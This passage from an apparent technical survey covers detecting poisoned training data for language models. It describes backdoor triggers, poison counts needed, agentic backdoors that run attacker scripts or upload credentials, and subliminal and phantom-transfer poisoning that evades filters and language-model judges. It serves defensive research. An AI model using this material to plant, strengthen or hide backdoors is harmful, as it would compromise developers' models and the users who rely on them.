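| LESS | 90% | 24% | 12% | 7% |
| RepT | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

LESS, a widely used gradient method, put nine harmful examples in its top ten but only about 60 in its top 250. Judged by the top ten alone, it would have seemed nearly as good as RepT. On the backdoor, every method except RepT did little better than the 5% precision of a random ranking.

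A year later, three of the four researchers behind RepT published much less encouraging results. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) taught a model a conditional backdoor, in which a trigger leads to a wrong answer only in a certain context. The training set also included harmless decoys, which paired the same trigger in other contexts with the correct answer. A search that only finds the trigger will therefore collect decoys too. Ranking by similarity of activations selected 21% of the decoys, about twice as many as a random ranking did.

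Each training example was a science question with an answer and an explanation. Li and colleagues ran each method with several targets. A target is the aspect of the model's behavior that the method is used to explain. The default target is the model's error averaged over the whole response, and an alternative is the model's score for the single token that gives the answer. The table shows average precision across recall levels. A random ranking scored 0.105.

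| Method | Target: whole response | Target: answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| TRAK | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| LESS | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| TracIn | 0.48 | 0.87 |

With the default target, three of the four methods did no better than chance. TracIn did best, perhaps because it adds up gradient products from several points during training. By the end of training, a model may have learned a backdoor so well that its gradients on the poisoned examples carry little information. But TracIn's score with this target varied widely between training runs.

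RepT's results looked so much better partly because its test used a simpler backdoor, in which the trigger alone was enough to activate it, while the conditional-backdoor test included decoys. The choice of target also contributed. RepT uses the start of the answer, which works well if poisoned answers differ from normal ones there, while the later study's default target mixes one wrong token with a long explanation. Prevalence doesn't explain the difference, because about 10% of the examples in the conditional-backdoor test were poisoned, twice the share in the RepT test, which should have made them easier to find.

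The two studies also disagree less than they seem to. The later one did not test RepT, and LESS performed at about chance on the backdoors in both studies. Whether RepT can find a conditional backdoor is still unknown.

### The searcher has to know what went wrong

Using the answer token as the target assumes that the searcher already knows the fault is in the answer. In another test, Li and colleagues corrupted the answers in some examples and the explanations in others. Searches with targets based on the answer found the corrupted answers with an average precision of 0.64 to 0.94, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 when the target was based on the explanation. The order reversed for corrupted explanations, where gradient similarity scored 0.60 when aimed at the explanation and 0.24 when aimed at the model's preference for one answer over the others.

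The best target also depends on the method. When Li and colleagues searched for mislabelled photographs, changing the target from the model's overall error to its score for the correct class raised TracIn's average precision from 0.35 to 0.60, but lowered an influence-function method's from 0.54 to 0.42. Searching by activations alone did about as well as chance, because a photograph of a dog produces the same activations whether it is labelled "dog" or "cat".

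No method is best in every setting. In *DATE-LM* (2025), a set of standard tests for data attribution in language models, LESS performed well in most of the experiments. In one setting, the researchers deleted the 30 training examples that each method ranked as most unsafe and retrained the model. Deleting the examples LESS chose improved safety more than deleting those chosen by Wildguard, the best moderation classifier in the comparison. Yet LESS did badly on both of the backdoors above. To choose a method, a searcher could plant some examples similar to the seed in a copy of the corpus and see which method recovers them best, although that method may not be the best at finding examples unlike the seed.

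### Harm that nobody planted

In most of these tests, researchers planted the bad examples so that they would know which ones a search should find. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the AI research company Goodfire, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a fault that arose by accident in the model OLMo 2 7B. Its developers published versions from before and after a late stage of training. In that stage, each training example is a pair of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and the model learns to favour the preferred kind. After this training, the model complied with many harmful requests that it used to refuse, provided the request came with a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

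The seed consisted of 150 such requests that the earlier version refused and the later one answered. The search had three steps:

1. For each request, subtract the earlier model's activations on the refusal from its activations on the harmful answer, then average these differences over all 150 requests.
2. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, subtract the activations on the rejected answer from those on the preferred answer.
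3. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between the two results.

These activations are averages over all the tokens, but the subtraction should remove much of what both answers to a prompt share, such as the prompt's subject. Adding the averaged difference vector to the earlier model's activations made that model comply with harmful requests too, but only when they included a formatting instruction, so the vector captured this particular fault fairly well.

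In the five highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The five lowest-ranked pairs had the opposite pattern, so the training data included examples of both preferred compliance and preferred refusal.

Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a version of LESS and $500 for scoring the answers' toxicity with a language model. The $30 excludes the cost of building the seed. Xiao and Aranguri began with 8,000 candidate requests. For each request, they sampled 100 answers from each version of the model with the formatting instruction and 100 without it, for a total of as many as 3.2 million answers. Scoring these with a language model would have cost thousands of dollars at the price of scoring the training pairs. A company that already had user reports of harmful answers could build a seed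 more cheaply.

### Retraining as a test of the search

Nobody had labelled the 378,000 pairs, so Xiao and Aranguri could not calculate precision or recall. Instead, they changed the training data, repeated the last stage of training and measured how often the new model complied with 120 harmful requests taken from real conversations.

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
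| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Drop the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not lower the model's scores in mathematics or instruction following, or make it refuse more harmless requests. With this many pairs removed, the other two ranking methods reduced harmful answers less than the activation method did, but both did better than it when only a small number were removed.

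Only the first row is a fairly direct test of the search. Swapping the answers adds thousands of new examples of refusal, which may offset harmful pairs that the search missed. Dropping four source models removes everything they contributed, including pairs that no ranking would have flagged. This is practical when records show where each example came from, but it also discards harmless pairs.

Even the first row is hard to translate into recall. Suppose a corpus contains 500 poisoned examples and the backdoor needs 250 of them to work. A search that flags 200 poisoned examples and nothing else has perfect precision, but the 300 it missed are enough for the backdoor to work, so the search looks useless after retraining. A search with low recall can also look effective. Deep k-NN left most of the poisoned images in place, but the attack on the frog rarely succeeded afterwards.

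The conditional backdoor is a milder case of this. When Li and colleagues ran TracIn with the answer token as its target and removed the 10% of examples it ranked highest, the attack's success rate fell from 80.9% to about 5%. About 84% of the removed examples were poisoned, so roughly a fifth of the poison remained in the data.

Another test is to retrain on the suspect examples alone instead of removing them. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, did both. They fine-tuned a model on four collections (misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong mathematics), each of which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The model scored about 1% for "evil" behaviour when trained on the full set of insecure code, and about 10% when trained on a subset chosen for its estimated influence. This is good evidence that the ranking concentrated the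 examples responsible for the behaviour, but little evidence of how many it missed. Removing the highest-ranked examples is a better test of that.

Kowal and colleagues start from a trait instead of a particular answer, because ordinary influence functions tend to favour training texts that share words with the answer. When they traced one answer, the top results included groups of texts about legal terms and tax relief, which the query had mentioned in passing. They replaced the answer with a direction in the model's activations that represents the trait, such as the difference between "evil" and normal responses. The top results were then about subjects like oppression and crime, and mostly came from the misaligned training data.

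Two simpler versions, which compare activations with that direction and compute no gradients, ran more than 20 times faster. According to *Concept Influence*, they often did as well as influence functions but became less reliable when the training data differed greatly from the situations in which the model misbehaved. This is a serious limitation when training on insecure code causes bad behaviour in ordinary conversation. On OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations, one of the fast versions did best. Training on the 5% of conversations it ranked safest produced a model as capable as one trained on the full set, with a substantially lower "evil" score. This is useful to a developer who can do without 95% of the data, but it does not identify which of the discarded conversations were harmful.

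Retraining is a realistic check for fine-tuning data because a developer can rerun fine-tuning in hours or days. It is far less practical for pretraining. The check also needs a control, because any change to the data can slightly change a model's behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri compared their results with models retrained after removing the same number of pairs at random.

### Do harmless-looking examples count as "the rest"?

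Searches by effect sometimes find examples that no reviewer would call unsafe. In 2024, He and colleagues used gradients and activations to search ordinary instruction data for examples that resembled harmful ones. Fine-tuning on the benign-looking examples they selected weakened a model's safety training. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), which describes He and colleagues' work as a form of data attribution, is one of several later attempts to filter out such examples before fine-tuning.

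A plausible explanation is that the two kinds of example teach some of the same habits. A numbered recipe and numbered instructions for making a weapon both train the model to answer immediately and in full. The recipe contains nothing harmful, but it may make the model a little less likely to refuse.

Whether the search should flag the recipe depends on the purpose of the search. Someone removing illegal or abusive material should leave the recipe in the corpus and count it as a false positive if it is flagged. Someone trying to keep a model safe has good reason to remove it, or at least to balance it with examples of refusal. For that second purpose, a moderation classifier that passes the recipe has missed an example it needed to catch, even though the text itself is harmless.

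The second definition makes nearly every other part of the search harder. A reviewer cannot confirm a hit by reading it, and retraining to test each example separately would take too much compute. The number of bad examples, R, is also no longer fixed, because the same recipe might weaken one model and not another, or do harm only when the corpus contains few examples of refusal. A recall guarantee requires a fixed set of positives, so it could cover these examples only if the searcher also fixed the model, the other training data and the size of effect that counts as harm.

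Deleting an explicit jailbreak loses almost nothing of value, but deleting every clear, direct set of instructions would make a model less helpful. A searcher could keep one list of examples that are visibly unsafe and another of examples that look harmless but seem to make the model less safe. Reviewers can check the first list one example at a time. The second is better tested as a group, by retraining without it and measuring both safety and usefulness. Even that test would miss some cases, such as a trait that passes to a model through data with no visible connection to the trait.

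## 250 poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus: what can be certified and at what cost

Retraining can test whether a search of fine-tuning data worked, but repeating a large pretraining run is usually far too expensive. Estimating how much poison remains in a pretraining corpus therefore depends mostly on sampling. Sampling works well when bad documents are fairly common, but an attack on pretraining data may need very few.

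### What 250 documents did

Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a small fixed number of documents would be enough. The researchers were mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

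They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest received over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They ran each of these eight set-ups three times with each of 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, for a total of 72 models.

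Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model with the backdoor writes gibberish after the trigger. To detect this, the researchers had the models continue 300 texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations, which measures how unpredictable a text is. If the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was noticeably damaged.

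With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size by the end of training. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. It may have failed only narrowly, because charts published by Anthropic show the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models starting to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

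In smaller experiments, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The backdoor worked after about the same number of poisoned examples whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In fine-tuning, raising the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones an attacker needed.

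Producing gibberish is less harmful than stealing data or helping someone build a weapon. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The gibberish backdoor was also not tested against the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues took models with the German backdoor and trained them on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 such examples sharply reduced the attack's success in GPT-3.5, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. This test favoured the defender because the examples corrected exactly the behaviour the attacker planted.

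Ordinary data processing can also destroy crude poisons. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

### More harmful backdoors have needed more documents

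*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pretrained models on poisoned text and then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The most effective poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a programmer's note about a routine fix.

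The trigger was a file path that included the word "anthropic". When poison made up 0.1% of the training text (roughly 500,000 documents), the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts containing the trigger. On a single attempt, the rate was about 51%. With 250 poisoned documents, the agents never produced the command.

It is unclear whether a constant number of poisoned documents is enough for this attack. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents gave a success rate of 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model but only 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model, which had trained on more clean text. But each figure comes from one training run, and success rates across three runs of a single set-up at the higher dose ranged from 3.8% to 20%.

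In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker fine-tunes an agent to upload the user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026. Across 161 training runs, the agent never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples. The poisoned share of the data again mattered little, since smaller numbers failed even when they made up nearly half the data. Near the threshold, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7% across four runs that differed only in their random seed.

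| Planted behaviour | Training stage | Too few poisons | Enough for some effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | 100 | 250 |
| Uploading credentials (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | Fewer than 750 | Often about 1,000 |
| Running a downloaded script (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining | 250 | 2,500, on 1.4% of prompts in one run |

A defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so 250 is a reasonable number for testing what a certificate can do.

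### What a certificate costs

Suppose 250 documents in a corpus of a billion are poisoned. A person reading at random would find about one poisoned document in every 4 million. The rule of Lewis and colleagues requires 59 randomly found positives to certify 95% recall with 95% confidence, which would mean reading about 236 million documents. At 300 documents a day, one person would need more than 2,000 years.

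A language model is much cheaper. The table is based on CodeTracer's price of about 0.07 cents per document, but scoring a pair of chat answers in the OLMo study cost about twice that.

| Certified recall | Random poisons needed | Documents to read | Cost | Poisons that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9 | 36 million | $24,000 | 75 |
| 80% | 14 | 56 million | $37,000 | 50 |
| 90% | 29 | 116 million | $77,000 | 25 |
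| 95% | 59 | 236 million | $156,000 | 12 |

Certifying 99% recall would take a random sample of 299 poisoned documents, but the corpus contains only 250. Reading all one billion documents would cost about $660,000 and still not complete the sample.

The reading needed for the certificate grows in proportion to the corpus. If an attack needs 250 poisoned documents whatever the size of the corpus, finding 59 of them by random sampling always means reading about 24% of the documents (59/250). Reading the whole corpus would take about four times as much work, and a searcher whose reviewer is good enough to support the certificate would then not need one.

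Sampling the discarded documents takes about as much work. Even if the search has found all 250 poisons, certifying 95% recall requires ruling out that 14 or more others remain, which takes a random sample of about 193 million documents containing no poisons. If the search had found 240 poisons and missed ten, its recall would be 96%, but it would fail this test about 90% of the time, because the sample needed to certify 95% would include at least one of the ten.

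These cost estimates also assume a reviewer that almost never makes a mistake. If a language model wrongly flags 0.1% of good documents, it will flag its first 59 "poisons" after reading about 59,000 documents, and almost certainly all 59 will be good. A certificate based on them would measure how well the search finds harmless documents that confuse the reviewer. If the model kept reading until it had flagged 59 real poisons, it would also flag about 236,000 good documents, and one person would need about two years to sort them out.

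Missed poisons are worse, because the certificate doesn't cover them. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of filters, including a language-model judge, on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones from a mathematics dataset. The poisons looked like ordinary questions and answers, and most configurations of the filters found none of them.

### Reading more where the classifier is suspicious

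A searcher can save effort by sampling suspicious documents more heavily and correcting for the uneven sampling afterwards, as AutoStop does. Suppose a classifier ranks 150 of the 250 poisons in its top million documents. The searcher reads that whole million, then draws another million at random from the remaining 999 million. Each of those remaining documents has a 1 in 999 chance of being drawn, so a poison found among them counts as 999 poisons in the estimate.

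About 90% of the time, the random sample of a million documents will contain none of the 100 poisoned documents that the search missed. The estimated total is then 150, which puts recall at 100% when it is actually 60%. About 9% of the time, the sample contains one, so the estimated total is 1,149 and the estimated recall is 13%. The estimates would average 250 over many samples, but a searcher has only one sample to work from.

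The searcher can be sure of finding every poison in the million top-ranked documents, provided the reviewer recognises them all. If a random sample of a million documents from the rest contains no poison, the rest could still hold nearly 3,000 poisons at 95% confidence. Knowing that every poison was in the top tenth of the ranking would cut the number of documents to review for a certificate tenfold, but the classifier's scores cannot establish that, because a poison it misses may rank anywhere.

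### Planting test documents

The searcher could write 59 poisons and hide them in the corpus instead of looking for 59 random ones. If the search finds them all, the searcher can certify 95% recall by the same arithmetic, and the only extra work is writing the documents.

However, the certificate applies only to documents produced in the same way as the planted ones. If the searcher plants copies of the gibberish documents used by Souly and colleagues, a search for random tokens may find all 59 and still miss every document like those used by Hu and colleagues, which state the rule in plain English. Planting 59 documents of each kind would certify recall for both, but not for designs the searcher didn't anticipate.

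A failed test is more useful than a passed one. If the search misses half of the planted documents that imitate the known poisons, it probably misses many real poisons too, so planting documents is a way to reject a bad search that takes little work.

The planted test documents also have to resemble real poisons when the search runs. Graf and colleagues simulated adding poisoned comments to web pages and putting the pages through a standard cleaning process. Only about 5.5% of the pages whose comment survived text extraction passed the later filters. A test document added after cleaning might be one the filters would have removed, which might make it easier to find than the poisons that got through. Someone not running the search should write the test documents and keep a list of them, so that the developer can remove them before training.

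### Estimating the total from two searches

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The Lincoln-Petersen formula does the same for two searches:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of poisons that each search found, and m is the number that both found. Suppose one search finds 150 poisons, another finds 100, and 60 appear in both. The second search found 60 of the first one's 150, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the poisons, the total is 100/0.4, or 250. Together the searches found 190 different poisons, so their combined recall is 76%.

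Like Chao's estimator, the formula assumes the searches are independent. Two searches that start from the same seed, or use similar embeddings, tend to find the same obvious poisons. Suppose neither search can find half of the 250. Of the other 125, one search finds 100 and the second finds 75, with 60 found by both. The formula gives a total of 125. The searches have found 115 between them, so the searcher would estimate recall at 92% when it is actually 46%.

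Small numbers make the estimate unstable even when the searches are independent. If each search finds ten poisoned documents and they have two in common, the estimated total is 50. With three in common it would be 33, and with one it would be 100.

The searcher can make the second search independent by using a random sample, but finding each poison then takes about 4 million readings again. If the searches are not independent, they provide an estimate rather than a certificate, and the estimate will usually be too low. It can still be a useful warning, because if two quite different searches find many poisons but share few, a large number probably remain.

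### Deleting or reviewing the flagged documents

A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag a million clean documents in this corpus. Even if it found all 250 poisoned documents, only about one in 4,000 flagged documents would be poisoned. Published filters can have much higher false-positive rates. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for collections that combine images and text, found an average of 98.4% of the poisons across 19 poisoned collections, but also flagged 5.4% of the clean examples.

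The table shows what it would take to review the good documents that such filters flag, assuming the same prices and reading speed as before.

| False-positive rate | Good documents flagged | Cost with a language model | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 million | $660 | 9 years |
| 1% | 10 million | $6,600 | 91 years |
| 5.4% | 54 million | $36,000 | 493 years |

Having a language model review the flagged documents costs little compared with training a large model, but it can put poisoned documents back into the corpus. Suppose the filter flags 245 of the 250 poisoned documents and a million good ones. Deleting everything flagged leaves five poisoned documents and loses 0.1% of the corpus. If a language model reviews the flagged documents first and recognises 60% of the poisoned ones, the developer keeps nearly all of the good documents but leaves 103 poisoned ones. Deletion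 is clearly the better choice for a pretraining corpus, since more web text is easy to get.

The choice is harder when the false positives fall on one subject. Many of the poisoned documents that Hu and colleagues wrote concern computer administration. If the corpus contained 5 million ordinary documents on that subject and all 1 million false positives were among them, deletion would remove a fifth of the model's material on it. A developer who read a few hundred of the flagged documents would notice this and could then add similar text from sources with a known history.

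Studies that remove dangerous knowledge from training data give the best evidence of how large deletions affect a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out text related to biological weapons. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks and resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. They could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

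Researchers at Anthropic also reported in 2025 on a model trained without text that a classifier had linked to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on ordinary tests did not fall significantly.

Both results suggest that a developer can delete a good deal of text on one subject without harming the model's other abilities. They are weaker evidence that filtering would stop a backdoor, because a classifier can recognise text about weapons by its subject, while a poisoned document may be about anything. Knowledge also builds up over many documents, so a filter that misses some of them can still reduce the model's knowledge, whereas a backdoor may remain intact if the filter removes millions of documents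 but misses the 250 poisoned ones.

### Is there a safe number of poisons to leave behind?

If 100 documents are too few for a backdoor, the searcher needs to find only 150 of the 250, a recall of 60%. This would also be cheaper to certify. To rule out 100 or more remaining poisons with 95% confidence, the searcher needs to check about 30 million random documents from the unflagged part and find no poison, which costs about $20,000 at the earlier price. The search would still have to leave far fewer than 100 to have a good chance of passing, because with 50 left, the sample would contain at least one of them more than three-quarters of the time.

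Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall, but judging by their own figures, lower recall may sometimes be enough. With the rare string as the trigger, an attack with about 500,000 documents succeeded on 10.5% of prompts on average, while single runs with 50,000 and 2,500 documents succeeded on about 1%. A filter with 90% recall might therefore have stopped most of this attack. Applied to 250 poisoned documents, the same filter would leave 25, well below the number Souly and colleagues found necessary to make a model produce gibberish.

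The threshold depends on details the defender may not know or control. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to switch languages, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20 as they raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A developer chooses the learning rate but can't measure the threshold in advance without knowing which behaviour an attacker has planted. In the credential-stealing attack, changing only the random seed could affect whether a given number of poisoned examples was enough.

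An attacker can also make each poison more effective by strengthening its trigger. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) derived how strong a trigger has to be when poisons make up a share π of the data. They model the network as a single artificial neuron and the trigger as a shift in its input, with the size of the shift as the trigger's strength. As π shrinks, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2) if the neuron can only draw a straight boundary between classes, but only as π^(−1/4) if it can learn a feature that detects the trigger, as modern networks do.

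Suppose a search removes 240 of 250 poisons, cutting their share by a factor of 25. The attacker would then need a trigger five times as strong in the first case, but only about 2.2 times as strong in the second. In experiments with neural networks on small image collections, learning features also lowered the necessary strength. What makes a trigger stronger is less clear in text, so these factors do not translate directly into a number of documents.

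Poisoned documents can also contain different amounts of poison. Anthropic points out that an attacker who can get one page into the training data could make that page longer. A certificate that fewer than 100 poisoned documents remain would not rule out one page with hundreds of copies of the trigger and the unwanted response.

The attacker also chooses how many poisons to plant, and could plant 5,000 so that 250 remain after a search with 95% recall. Graf and colleagues estimate that about 0.13% of attempts to post a poisoned comment on a random web page would get the comment into a training corpus. At that rate, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to plant 250 poisons and 3.8 million to plant 5,000. Most attempts fail because only 3.4% of pages have a comment section. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections might need about 6,300 comments for 250 poisons and 126,000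 for 5,000, although a short comment may affect a model less than the long documents Souly and colleagues used.

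## Attackers who plan for the search, and harm that no document shows

Planting more documents can beat a search, but it takes a lot of resources. An attacker who expects a search can instead make the poison harder to find or recognise. In the extreme case, no single document contains anything a reviewer could object to. Cloud and colleagues described such a case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. A student language model trained on data written by a teacher model picks up one of the teacher's traits, even though the data contain no reference to it.

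### A preference passed on through numbers

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the original experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and then had it continue 30,000 short lists of numbers. A filter discarded every answer that was not a correctly formatted list of numbers, and they trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student started as the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction. A control student was trained on lists from a teacher that had no instruction.

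Many students came to share the teacher's preference, and the effect was strongest when the researchers replaced animals with politicians. A control student based on Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred Trump. But Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on number lists from teachers that preferred those animals, and another model, Ministral 8B, hardly changed.

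There was almost nothing in the lists for a filter to detect. A simple classifier trained to tell the biased teacher's lists from the control lists had an AUC of 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary prose can also carry a preference. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher biased toward dolphins paraphrased other texts faithfully. Training on the paraphrases made students about 19 percentage points more likely to prefer dolphins when the texts were unrelated to that preference, and 18 points more likely when the texts contradicted it.

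Transfer is strongest when the teacher and student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved that, in this case, one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, as summarised in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026). *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the training settings, while the Llama student did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and another model, OLMo, in either direction.

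The training method also matters. Using 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, Feng and colleagues found that a student named the cat 3% of the time when all its parameters were updated, and 87% of the time when only a very small set of added parameters was trained. With 500,000 lists, both methods passed on the preference strongly. The same list can therefore harm one student but not another, as is also true of recipes that weaken a model's refusals.

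A search from a seed relies on four assumptions: that a reviewer can recognise a bad example, that the embedding separates bad examples from good ones, that the seed resembles the other bad examples, and that the seed is genuine. Subliminal data break the first two without anyone intending it. An attacker can try to break any of the four.

### Can a reviewer recognise the poison?

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) turned subliminal learning into an attack that also works between unrelated models. They had a teacher model answer ordinary instructions, and told it to be concise and to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism. They then removed every answer that a keyword list or a language model connected with the target. The remaining data looked like a collection of short answers, but training on it gave several other models the same preference.

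They tested 11 defences that work on the data. Some were unrealistically strong, including a language-model judge that received a full description of the attack and its target. In the detection tests, no filter caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, and the filters flagged clean examples at about the same rate. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target as its favourite after training on the data each defence left. For models trained on clean data, the rate was close to zero.

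| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Judge told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrase every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Classifier trained on known poisons | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The last row is the closest to a search from a seed. The classifier learned from 2,000 examples from each of the four poisoned datasets and 2,000 clean ones, far more than a searcher would normally have. It still sorted only about 30% of examples into the correct group out of five, compared with 20% for random guessing.

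The judge's poor result is weaker evidence against using a judge than it seems, because Draganov and colleagues had already screened the poison with the same language model when they made it. Feng and colleagues gave a sample of the Catholicism data to a different model. Roughly one answer in 200 contained words such as "grace" or "reverence", and the model rejected about half of these and 2% of the others. When they filtered a new dataset with this second model, students named Catholicism about half as often in one of the set-ups. So the phantom data contain faint traces of their meaning, and a better reviewer can remove some of them, though lists of numbers may contain no such traces.

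A defender can also review a whole dataset at once. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, a method that takes a dataset and tries to recover a prompt that reveals the teacher's trait. When the researchers diluted the biased lists with harmless ones, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same dilution at which the data began to change a student. Language models that simply read the data are less reliable. According to a comment on *subliminal learning across models*, Claude identified the poison in one of three datasets when told only that the data might be poisoned.

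Egan and colleagues compare several datasets written by one teacher by fine-tuning the same model on each and recording how its parameters change. A trait should change them in much the same way every time, while the changes caused by the skills each task requires should vary. Suppose the changes along a "trait" direction are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and those along a "skill" direction are 2, 6 and 10. The average change is six times larger for the skill, but dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill, so the trait stands out. The method recovered animal preferences without any information about which animal to look for. But it always returns a direction, even when no trait exists, so a person has to exaggerate that direction in the model and see what the model starts to talk about.

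Both methods can flag a dataset as bad without identifying any bad documents in it. This is less of a drawback for phantom data than for a rare backdoor. Draganov and colleagues found that the strength of their attack depended on the poison's share of the data. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000. An attacker who can supply only 250 documents to a web-scale corpus would probably achieve nothing with this attack.

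### Does the embedding separate good from bad?

Filters that look for unusual examples have a long record of failing against attackers who expect them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters that discard training examples far from the rest by some measure, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Older attacks, which weren't designed to evade such filters, all failed. Attacks designed to pass them, using poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data, raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%. The attacker had large advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure.

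Some of these attacks worked by putting many poisoned examples in nearly the same place. A common filter discards any example that is far from its five nearest neighbours, but an example with five near-copies passes easily. A search from a seed would find these copies easily, since they are so close to any one verified poisoned example. To evade both methods, an attacker has to spread the poisoned examples among ordinary ones and still have the attack work.

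Later defences examined a neural network's internal representations instead of the raw data, and attackers adapted. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* attributes these defences' failures to the assumption that poisons lie far from clean data. Four filters of this kind, including activation clustering, failed to stop the phantom attack. For lists of numbers, this separation may not exist. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared a model's activations on 512 subliminal examples and 512 control examples and found no sign of the hidden animal.

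Gradients contain more information than activations. In the same work, gradients on one kind of subliminal data pointed towards the trait, but the researchers doubted that they could have interpreted them without already knowing the answer. A searcher with a seed of bad outputs knows part of the answer. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, used answers that named the target animal to rank the lists by their estimated influence. For a Qwen student with dogs as the target, training on the top 30% of lists had the same effect as training on the whole set, and training on only the lowest-ranked lists removed the preference. The ranking worked less well for elephants, and on an OLMo model it did almost nothing for two of the three animals.

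Scoring single tokens worked better than scoring whole lists, probably because the signal is in a few tokens scattered across many lists. A developer can set the training program to ignore the suspect tokens, but token scores don't help someone who has to decide which documents to delete.

### Does the seed resemble the rest, and is it genuine?

An attacker can also run several campaigns that have nothing in common. If there are five of equal size and the whole seed comes from one, a search that finds only examples similar to the seed cannot exceed 20% recall.

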